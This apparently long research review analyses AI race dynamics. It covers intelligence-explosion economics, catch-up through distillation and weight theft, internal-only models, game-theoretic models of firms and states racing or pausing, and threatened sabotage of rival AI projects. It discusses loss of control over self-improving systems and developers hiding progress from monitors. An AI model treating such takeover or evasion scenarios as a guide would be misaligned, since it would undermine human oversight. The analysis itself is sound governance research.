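The first specification treats computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, developers used about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee. The second specification instead uses the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. Its elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

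If the first result is right, a software explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If the second is right, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every developer used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If computing power were the right input, as the first estimate assumes, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation should not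 have changed the result, but it did.

If large experiments are the bottleneck, a developer with many more AI researchers than its rival, but no more chips, would pull ahead only slowly. Automation would then leave the ranking of developers with similar computing power unchanged.

### How followers could catch up

A follower can use the models the leader sells to catch up. Suppose a leader builds three generations of models, each of which helps to build the next, and then releases the third. The follower could use that model to build a fourth generation without having paid for the first three, and might even take the lead. The leader could forbid this in its terms of service, but to enforce the ban it would have to distinguish a follower's AI research from ordinary programming.

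A rival can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models, and it has withheld their full reasoning to make copying harder.

A rival could get even the leader's unreleased models by stealing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a thief with fewer chips may soon fall behind. In the example with r = 2, suppose a rival steals the leader's model when it reaches a capability of 4, and the rival's k is half the leader's. Two months later, the leader has reached 12 and the thief 6.

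*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that knowledge spreading from the leader to a follower closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, about 10.6 per cent. In an illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress this way. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these inputs to match a scenario, so they are not measurements of real rivals.

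Under the same rule, copying at a fixed rate limits the gap if the leader's monthly advantage is steady, but not if that advantage keeps growing. If the leader gains two points of capability a month more than the follower gains from its own research, the gap stops growing at about 19 points, because the follower then closes 10.6 per cent of it, or two points, each month by copying. If self-improvement raised the leader's advantage to 20 points a month, the gap would grow towards 188 points.

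### Keeping the best models internal

A leader can cut off most of this help, apart from theft, by not releasing its best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The researchers were more divided on whether developers would publicly deploy models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep these models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The sample may not be typical, since the interviewers invited 182 people to get 25 interviews and looked for people who had worked on the subject.

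The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers mentioned scarce computing power, which a developer can use either to serve customers or to do research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. A model that worked this well would be worth more inside the company than on the market.

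But financial pressure came up in 10 interviews as a reason to release models. A start-up founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. A developer that withholds its best model may therefore lose some of the income that pays for its chips. One researcher expected developers to compromise by keeping the strongest model to themselves and selling cheaper ones distilled from it. Rivals could then learn only from the weaker models.

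Secrecy can also make open models, whose weights anyone can download, seem closer to the leaders than they are. The measured lag compares open models only with the commercial models that leaders have released. If a leader uses a model internally for six months before release, and an open model matches it three months after release, the measured lag is three months but the true lag is nine. The measured lag could stay the same or even fall while the leader's real lead grew. Secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust each other to show restraint.

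### When a lead lasts

A wide lead held for a few months matters most if the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) proposes an economic counterpart. A country or bloc has this advantage when capability, use of AI and investment reinforce one another so strongly that the gap keeps widening and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. The leader gains far greater resources, but Sytsma does not assume that it would use them to coerce anyone.

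Sytsma's model follows two blocs and the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. Taken alone, the technology gap changes at a fixed percentage rate. The spread of knowledge halves the gap in about 2.3 years at a rate of −30 per cent a year, while self-improvement doubles it in about 1.4 years at +50 per cent. Sytsma measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it squares the ratio between the blocs' technology levels. A leader 1.25 times as advanced as its rival would become 1.56 times as advanced.

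Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which one bloc started 3 to 24 months ahead of another. The gap closed in about a fifth of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of simulations, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Longer head starts made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged.

Self-improvement was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the growth rate of the technology gap evenly from −30 to +50 per cent, so the gap was self-reinforcing from the start in over 60 per cent of the runs. The rate then stayed the same for 20 years, and software progress had no ceiling that would let the gap close again. He also assumed that AI can replace all human labour and that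 its owners can control it.

Comparing the model's cases with and without self-improvement depends less on how often each occurs. Sytsma let the follower adopt policies that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware once the leader had five times the follower's income. The strongest policies prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Acting earlier helped, but the strongest policies still prevented such a gap in only about a quarter of the cases with self-improvement.

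The remaining 4 per cent of hundredfold gaps came almost entirely from reinvestment. Higher income paid for more hardware, which allowed wider use of AI and raised income further. This loop could also turn a brief software lead into a lasting advantage, because a leader that used its few months ahead to earn money and secure chips would still have those chips after its rival caught up in software.

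### Software, chips and factories

How easily a leader can widen its lead depends on what drives the takeoff. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three kinds in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software explosion, AI improves only software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, which take factories many months to produce in quantity. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the chip factories, which currently takes years.

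A software explosion would concentrate power the most. Whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms could run it without anyone else's help. It would most likely happen in the United States, and a single company might pull far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to the firms and countries that supply chips and chip-making machines, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and large-scale construction. China and the Gulf states could play a large part in it because they can expand industry quickly.

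Self-improvement through software alone concentrates power most, but it is also the least certain to keep accelerating. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent if AI also improves chip design, and 90 per cent if it improves chip production as well. They stress that these numbers are very rough.

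One scenario they find plausible is a fast software explosion that slows after about a thousandfold improvement, followed by a slower industrial explosion. Followers could then match the leader's software while the new chip factories were still being built. Unless the leader had used its lead to secure chips and suppliers, the next stage would favour whoever could build fastest, which might be a different country.

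## When would profit-seeking developers slow down on their own?

A developer that slows down gives up some profit now for a better chance of earning profit later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when companies that care only about profit would make that trade without a government forcing them. They find that these companies race when the risk of disaster is low and slow down when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

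### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The two economists model a pair of firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its progress so far. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that existing safety methods can handle, rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing means developing at speed g so that capability stays exactly at the threshold.

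There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate above the threshold may be constant or rise with the distance from it. During a pause, the risk continues until safety methods catch up with the capability of the existing system.

A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. In the example below, α is 2, β is 1, and g, the speed of pacing relative to racing, is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of time. If both pace, it grows at half that rate. Firms discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because an endless race without disasters would otherwise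 be worth an infinite amount.

### When racing, pacing or both can last

If two equally advanced firms at the threshold race together instead of pacing together, their profit growth rate is 0.5 higher, but they face a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold. Racing together is therefore worth more to both firms when λ is below 0.5. In that case, no promise to pace can last, because a firm that races can get at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does.

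Slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. By dropping from speed 1 to speed 0.5, it gives up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1 in its own profit and avoids the hazard λ. Slowing down alone pays only if λ is above 1. Fudenberg and Koh's main result combines the two comparisons:

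| Hazard rate | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From there to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the firms play a coordination game, so whether the leader slows down depends on how it expects its rival to respond. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4 times current profit, while racing together is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.345. A firm at the threshold with a capability lead of 0.1 gets 0.345 if it races. If it paces until its rival catches up, it gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again.

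The pacing equilibrium also requires a leader to let its rival catch up, because the firm that is behind races until the two are level. A leader will not do this if safety has fallen too far behind, since it would lose growth while remaining exposed to disaster. Level firms will not pause in that case either. With a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two level firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, they race forever. Firms that would have paced from the start may therefore refuse to pause once they are well past the threshold.

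If one unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Below that level, the firms in the example race, because racing multiplies their profits by 2.7 a year, while pacing multiplies them by only 1.65. The values of α and β are illustrative, but the example shows how much risk a company may accept if it counts only its own profits.

Stronger rivalry can make it easier for firms to pace together. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, each firm's progress comes almost entirely at the other's expense, so they earn little if both race. The level of risk above which they can pace together falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the level above which a firm would slow down alone stays at 1.

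### How a takeoff moves the cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh fix the maximum speed at 1, but a takeoff would raise it. Rescaling their model to a maximum speed of v, which they do not do themselves, changes the lower cutoff to (v − g)(α − β) and the upper one to (v − g)α. The discount rate must then exceed v(α − β).

If the maximum speed triples to 3 and safety still advances at 0.5, the hazard cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1 to 2.5 and 5. A constant hazard of 2, which was high enough to rule out racing before the takeoff, is now too low to sustain pacing. The firms accept the same danger because racing brings so much more growth.

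If the maximum speed of development tripled, safety would have to advance five times as fast as before, at 2.5, to bring the cutoffs back to 0.5 and 1. If safety only tripled in speed, to 1.5, the cutoffs would be 1.5 and 3. Firms would therefore have more reason to race than before, even if AI systems accelerated safety research as much as capability research.

Assuming a constant hazard may overstate this effect. If risk grows with distance above the threshold, a faster race also becomes dangerous sooner. Fudenberg and Koh account for this with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. If the hazard is 6.4 times the distance above the threshold and the discount rate is 4, the effective hazard is 0.74 at a maximum speed of 1, which is 48 per cent above the lower cutoff for that speed. At a maximum speed of 3, it is 2.85, which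 is 14 per cent above the corresponding cutoff. Pacing remains possible at both speeds, but by a smaller percentage margin at the higher one. How much a takeoff weakens restraint thus depends on how quickly risk rises as capability outruns safety, which nobody has measured.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a monitoring lag L, the time between developing a model internally and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it, and the model doesn't affect profit or risk until then. To sustain pacing, each firm paces until it sees the other speed up, and then races forever.

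A firm that breaks this arrangement can race unnoticed for a time L and gain a capability lead of L(1 − g). It keeps that lead for good, because its rival can race no faster than it does. With a constant hazard, the value of breaking the arrangement is

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL), where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ.

With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.7, a is 2.2 and b is 2.7. Cheating is worth 0.387 if the lag is 0.1 and 0.411 if it is 0.3. Pacing is worth 0.4 in both cases, so it survives the shorter lag but not the longer one. The limit depends strongly on the hazard:

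| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If time is measured in years, these limits range from a month at a hazard of 0.6 to about seven months at 0.9. But a discount rate of 3 a year is extreme, since it makes a profit one year away worth only 5 per cent of the same profit today. More patient firms tolerate longer lags. Halving the discount rate to 1.5, for example, raises the limit at a hazard of 0.7 from 0.20 to 0.47 years.

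A takeoff makes each month of secrecy more valuable. In the rescaled model, a firm that races unnoticed for a lag L gains a capability lead of L(v − g), where v is the maximum speed and g is the speed of safety progress. If v triples while g stays at 0.5, that lead becomes five times as large. With a discount rate of 4 and a hazard of 0.7, pacing is sustainable for lags of up to 0.14 at the original maximum speed. If the maximum speed triples and the hazard quadruples to 2.8, the longest sustainable lag is only 0.035. If developers keep more of their best models internal, as most of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected, the lag will grow at the same time as restraint requires a shorter one.

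Firms may therefore profit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR. A rival would need to know only how fast the developer was moving, so an evaluator could in principle report the speed and withhold the methods, if the rival trusted its measurements.

The assumption that models are harmless until they are deployed is doubtful for recursive self-improvement, because a developer could lose control of a system it used only for its own research. A cheating firm would then bear the risk before it earned any extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But a disaster could also happen before the rival knew the race had resumed.

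### If stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI at full speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can never restart. Risk comes only from pushing the frontier further, for example because a disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

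If only one firm is still developing, it continues as long as the proportional gain in profit from further progress exceeds the hazard rate. This rule limits how far competition can push the frontier. The frontier advances at least as far as the point where a monopolist would stop, because in this model a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance. It advances no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed that an equally advanced rival was about to stop for good.

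If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the upper limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival will have nobody left to race against. The firm prefers both stopping to carrying on.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how dangerous the race can still be. Two firms compete for market share, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from better technology and 0.5 from a larger market share. The monopolist's stopping point is a capability of about 1.9, with a 44 per cent chance of disaster on the way. The upper limit is about 3.5, with a 78 per cent chance. If the firms always split the market evenly, both would stop at about 1.0, with a 22 per cent chance. Immediate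 monitoring ends the race in this example, but probably too late.

If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, there can be no upper limit on how long they race. In another example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and each firm would like to stop at once if its rival did the same. If news of a rival's stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster occurs.

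That is a very long delay, since a disaster would take only one unit of time to arrive on average. At the cutoff, the news has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the rival before a disaster. Even this small chance makes stopping worthwhile, because a safe future is worth 10 times current profit and an endless race only about 1.2 times. With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, though both firms may wait at first because each would like the other to stop before it does. In general, once monitoring is fast enough, the extra progress they make while waiting shrinks towards zero as the delay in the news gets shorter.

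### Trust, and how faster news can hurt

A more serious obstacle is the fear that a rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a small change to the last example. Each firm is either rational or of a type that races forever, and neither firm knows which type the other is. With an average delay of 2.5, there are three zones of trust:

- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.0 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational.
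- Between 8.0 and 20.6 per cent, rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race until disaster.
- Above 20.6 per cent, there is a limit on how likely two rational firms are to race forever. The limit is 37 per cent when trust is at 30 per cent, and 0.4 per cent when trust is at 80 per cent.

The levels of trust are low because safety is worth so much in this example. They would be higher if firms were less patient.

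One might expect faster monitoring to help at every level of trust. But if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at 8.3 per cent, shorter delays have the following effects:

| Average delay | What can happen between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 | They race forever with a probability of at most 90% |
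| None | They race forever with a probability of at most 30% |

When firms agree to stop on the same date, each has to stop before it knows that the other has. A firm could instead keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If that proof would be slow to arrive, waiting for it means a long and dangerous period of racing, so the firm may prefer to stop on the agreed date. If firms can learn of a stop sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if they can learn of it sooner still, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

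In this example, faster news does harm only when trust is between roughly 7 and 12 per cent. At higher trust, it moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the safest one. The example is a weak argument against monitoring in general, but it suggests that developers who trust each other very little need more than a modest improvement in monitoring.

### Other assumptions behind restraint

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, a disaster harms both players equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, so a larger potential disaster does not slow the race. It even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy their systems at an expected loss.

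Most of the difference comes from the bleaker argument's assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that each player expects the other to press ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the second-place firm still earns profits, and a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too. But part of the bleaker argument also holds in their model. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, because the more capable firm determines the risk. If a takeoff gives its winner a decisive strategic advantage, racing becomes more likely than *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* implies.

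The preemption paper offers two remedies: making a developer liable for both players' losses, and sharing the winner's prize with the loser. No one can enforce liability after an existential disaster, so it would have to deter developers beforehand.

More rivals probably also make racing more likely. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn. But it is harder for a developer to trust that several rivals are all willing to stop. If it thinks each of four rivals has a 90 per cent chance of being willing, and these chances are independent, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 per cent.

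Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. In the model, above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though success has a negative expected value for them. When more firms share the same total resources, they also put more into speed and less into safety, which raises the risk of disaster. These results don't show whether Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium would survive among five developers.

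Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers also assume that firms agree about the risk. In the first example, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, one firm might believe the hazard is 0.3 and the other might believe it is 0.8. The less worried firm prefers racing even to pacing together. The more worried firm would pace if its rival did, but it does better to race against a rival that races, so both race. A rival that sees no danger would act much like the type that never stops.

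A small disaster might change the optimist's mind and make pacing possible. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that such "warning shots" would fail because they don't reduce the reward for winning. Both could be true of different races, because a warning helps when firms underestimate the risk but not when they already know it and expect their rivals to race regardless.

The outcome is less clear if safety progress depends on the firms. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that it comes from outside and costs them nothing, but real developers do much of the safety research themselves. Each could leave it to the other, since both benefit from a higher threshold. That would slow safety progress and favour racing. AI systems might speed up safety research, which would favour pacing. But if the research needed more capable models, a pause would slow it too, and firms that had passed the threshold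 would have to wait longer. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse these effects. They find that, when the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

Their model also does not let a firm's capability speed up its progress. With recursive self-improvement, a firm that raced in secret could use its new models to accelerate further, so its capability lead would grow beyond L(v − g) and racing would be more attractive. If rivals could quickly copy what the firm had learned, its lead would shrink and it would gain less from cheating. The papers do not address which effect would be stronger.

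Finally, the firms modelled in both papers count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. The people who run AI companies presumably care about their own survival, and their boards may care about more than profit, so real developers could slow down at lower levels of risk than the model implies. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined, which fits a coordination game better than a prisoner's dilemma.

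However, cooperation for profit is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the discount rate and the hazard together are below α, two firms in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each firm accepts the danger of its rival's turn in exchange for a turn of its own.

A firm's decision to stop also depends on whether stopping would make it safe. If the technology remains dangerous once built, as it might if developers kept using a system they could not fully control, *Racing to Ruin* gives a different stopping rule. A firm continues only if its gain in profit from further progress exceeds the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 0.1 and an increase of 0.05 per unit of capability, the gain must exceed 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. If the hazard is already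 0.4, the gain must exceed only 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. A firm that would gain 0.15 therefore stops at the lower hazard but continues at the higher one, because it has less future profit left to protect.

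## Do rival states face the same choice as rival companies?

Two rival states may value winning, losing and disaster quite differently from two rival companies, because a state that loses the race may fear for its independence, while a company loses profit. No higher authority can hold a state's rivals to a promise to slow down. States can also use force against each other's AI projects, which gives them more choices than racing or slowing down.

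### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, then argues against it. The case assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achievable soon and that at least one rival state is racing to build it or soon will be. It also assumes that a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that other states' security will then depend on which state that is. If all four hold, a state that pauses alone lets its rival build AGI first, and still suffers if the rival loses control of it.

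*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also opposes racing, but gives an example that shows its appeal. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would leave the US at the mercy of either China or an uncontrolled system. A state that puts its own survival first considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead to halve its chance of suffering one of them, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

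Supporters of racing also argue that a lead can make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the US could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra safety work. The US could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength, according to the summary of his plan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Supporters also argue that slowing frontier AI development would slow safety research, which needs capable models.

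### When a pause serves both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues examine when a pause would be in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. There is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that hits both states if the winner raced, and no disaster if it paused.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the winner takes everything. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and can be far larger than 1. The other two variables are the capability gap Δ and the technological uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability.

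Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races alone then wins 82 per cent of the time. Its expected payoffs depend on C:

| | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 5, rival pauses | C = 5, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **Race** | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races.

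When there is a capability gap, it is also possible that only the laggard races. The table below applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two evenly matched states, and to two states where the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

| Outcome | Level states | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | C below 1.59 | C below 0.97 |
| Both pause only if they trust each other ("Trust") | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
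| Only the laggard races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | 0.97 to 3.66 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.86 | Above 3.66 |

A clear leader has little to gain from extra speed, so it pauses even when C is fairly low. The laggard has more reason to race, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. This could be a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because if the US slowed down to work on safety, that might give China its best chance to overtake.

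A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the cutoffs for level states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, lowering the cutoffs to 0.76 and 2.16. In practice, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always wins in their equations.

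A takeoff that made small leads decisive would reduce the role of luck. If σ falls to 0.05, evenly matched states race when C is below 2.17, and a pause depends on trust when C is between 2.17 and 53. In this model, then, a takeoff makes a pause depend much more on trust, though states could still avoid a race over most of the range up to 53.

### How solid are the model's inputs?

The 15 per cent figure has weak support. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5 per cent for human extinction, a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. None of these figures implies 15 per cent. They are also estimates of the risk from AI in general, whereas the 15 per cent figure is meant to be the risk that comes from racing.

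Because the model ties speed to risk, a lower risk would not simply make racing more attractive. If racing carries only a 5 per cent risk, it also brings only a third of the extra capability, and the cutoffs for level states become 2.93 and 5.16. If racing brought the same extra capability as before, the cutoffs would be 6.8 and 32.

The assumption that a pause removes all risk matters at least as much. In the model, states that pause still reach superintelligence, and reach it safely. A real pause might end before anyone knows how to control such a system.

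The value of C depends on how leaders compare defeat with disaster. If they think domination by a rival is as bad as extinction, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, C is 0 when the winner takes everything, and evenly matched states race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

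Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders' estimates of C are rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed it. But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and the polls are largely American. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so public concern has not clearly changed how the US government weighs the risk. The evidence also reveals little about what China's leaders think.

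### Would winning be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that these make a race to superintelligence self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear-armed state, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An advantage that large would also require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the developers did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, including the American democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

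They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game, because a state that wants only security gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped. In their example, the US goes ahead only because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. If an agreement brought that chance below 10 per cent, the US would be safer holding back.

The states in Roussel and colleagues' model also value victory itself, so they may race even when they are certain that the rival will pause. Whether real states face a trust dilemma depends partly on whether they want security or dominance. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", which is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's assumption.

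The danger of war is also uncertain, and it could be low for most of a race but rise sharply during a takeoff. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a state might risk war if its rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

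Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could also stay close by stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state attackers. An intelligence explosion might open a much larger gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI could not use its advantage.

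To express this argument as payoffs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view, in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. However, if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these numbers, any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race.

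Their case against racing therefore also depends on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, and on whether one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they do not think such certainty is realistic. Supporters of racing disagree with them mainly about whether it is.

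### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see little sign of it in China's public statements or conduct, and do not find the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China is racing "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China.

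If this is right, the United States could, by racing, create the rival it wants to defeat. But the evidence concerns public behaviour, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this doesn't show that the Chinese government has the same plan. Supporters of racing can also reply that China's intentions could change within months, while the United States might need years to regain a lost lead. The evidence is a reason not to treat a Chinese race as certain, but it cannot show how China would respond to a visible American takeoff.

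Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the US to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and its government to then want to use the lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the claim that safety research needs faster progress by arguing that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of models.

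### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might bring dominance or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reject a race for monopoly because they expect it to provoke attacks. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no state could check that its rivals had stopped.

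A state would start by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage the training of a model, for example by recruiting insiders to tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and eventually bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already vulnerable to such attacks, because they cannot currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take years longer.

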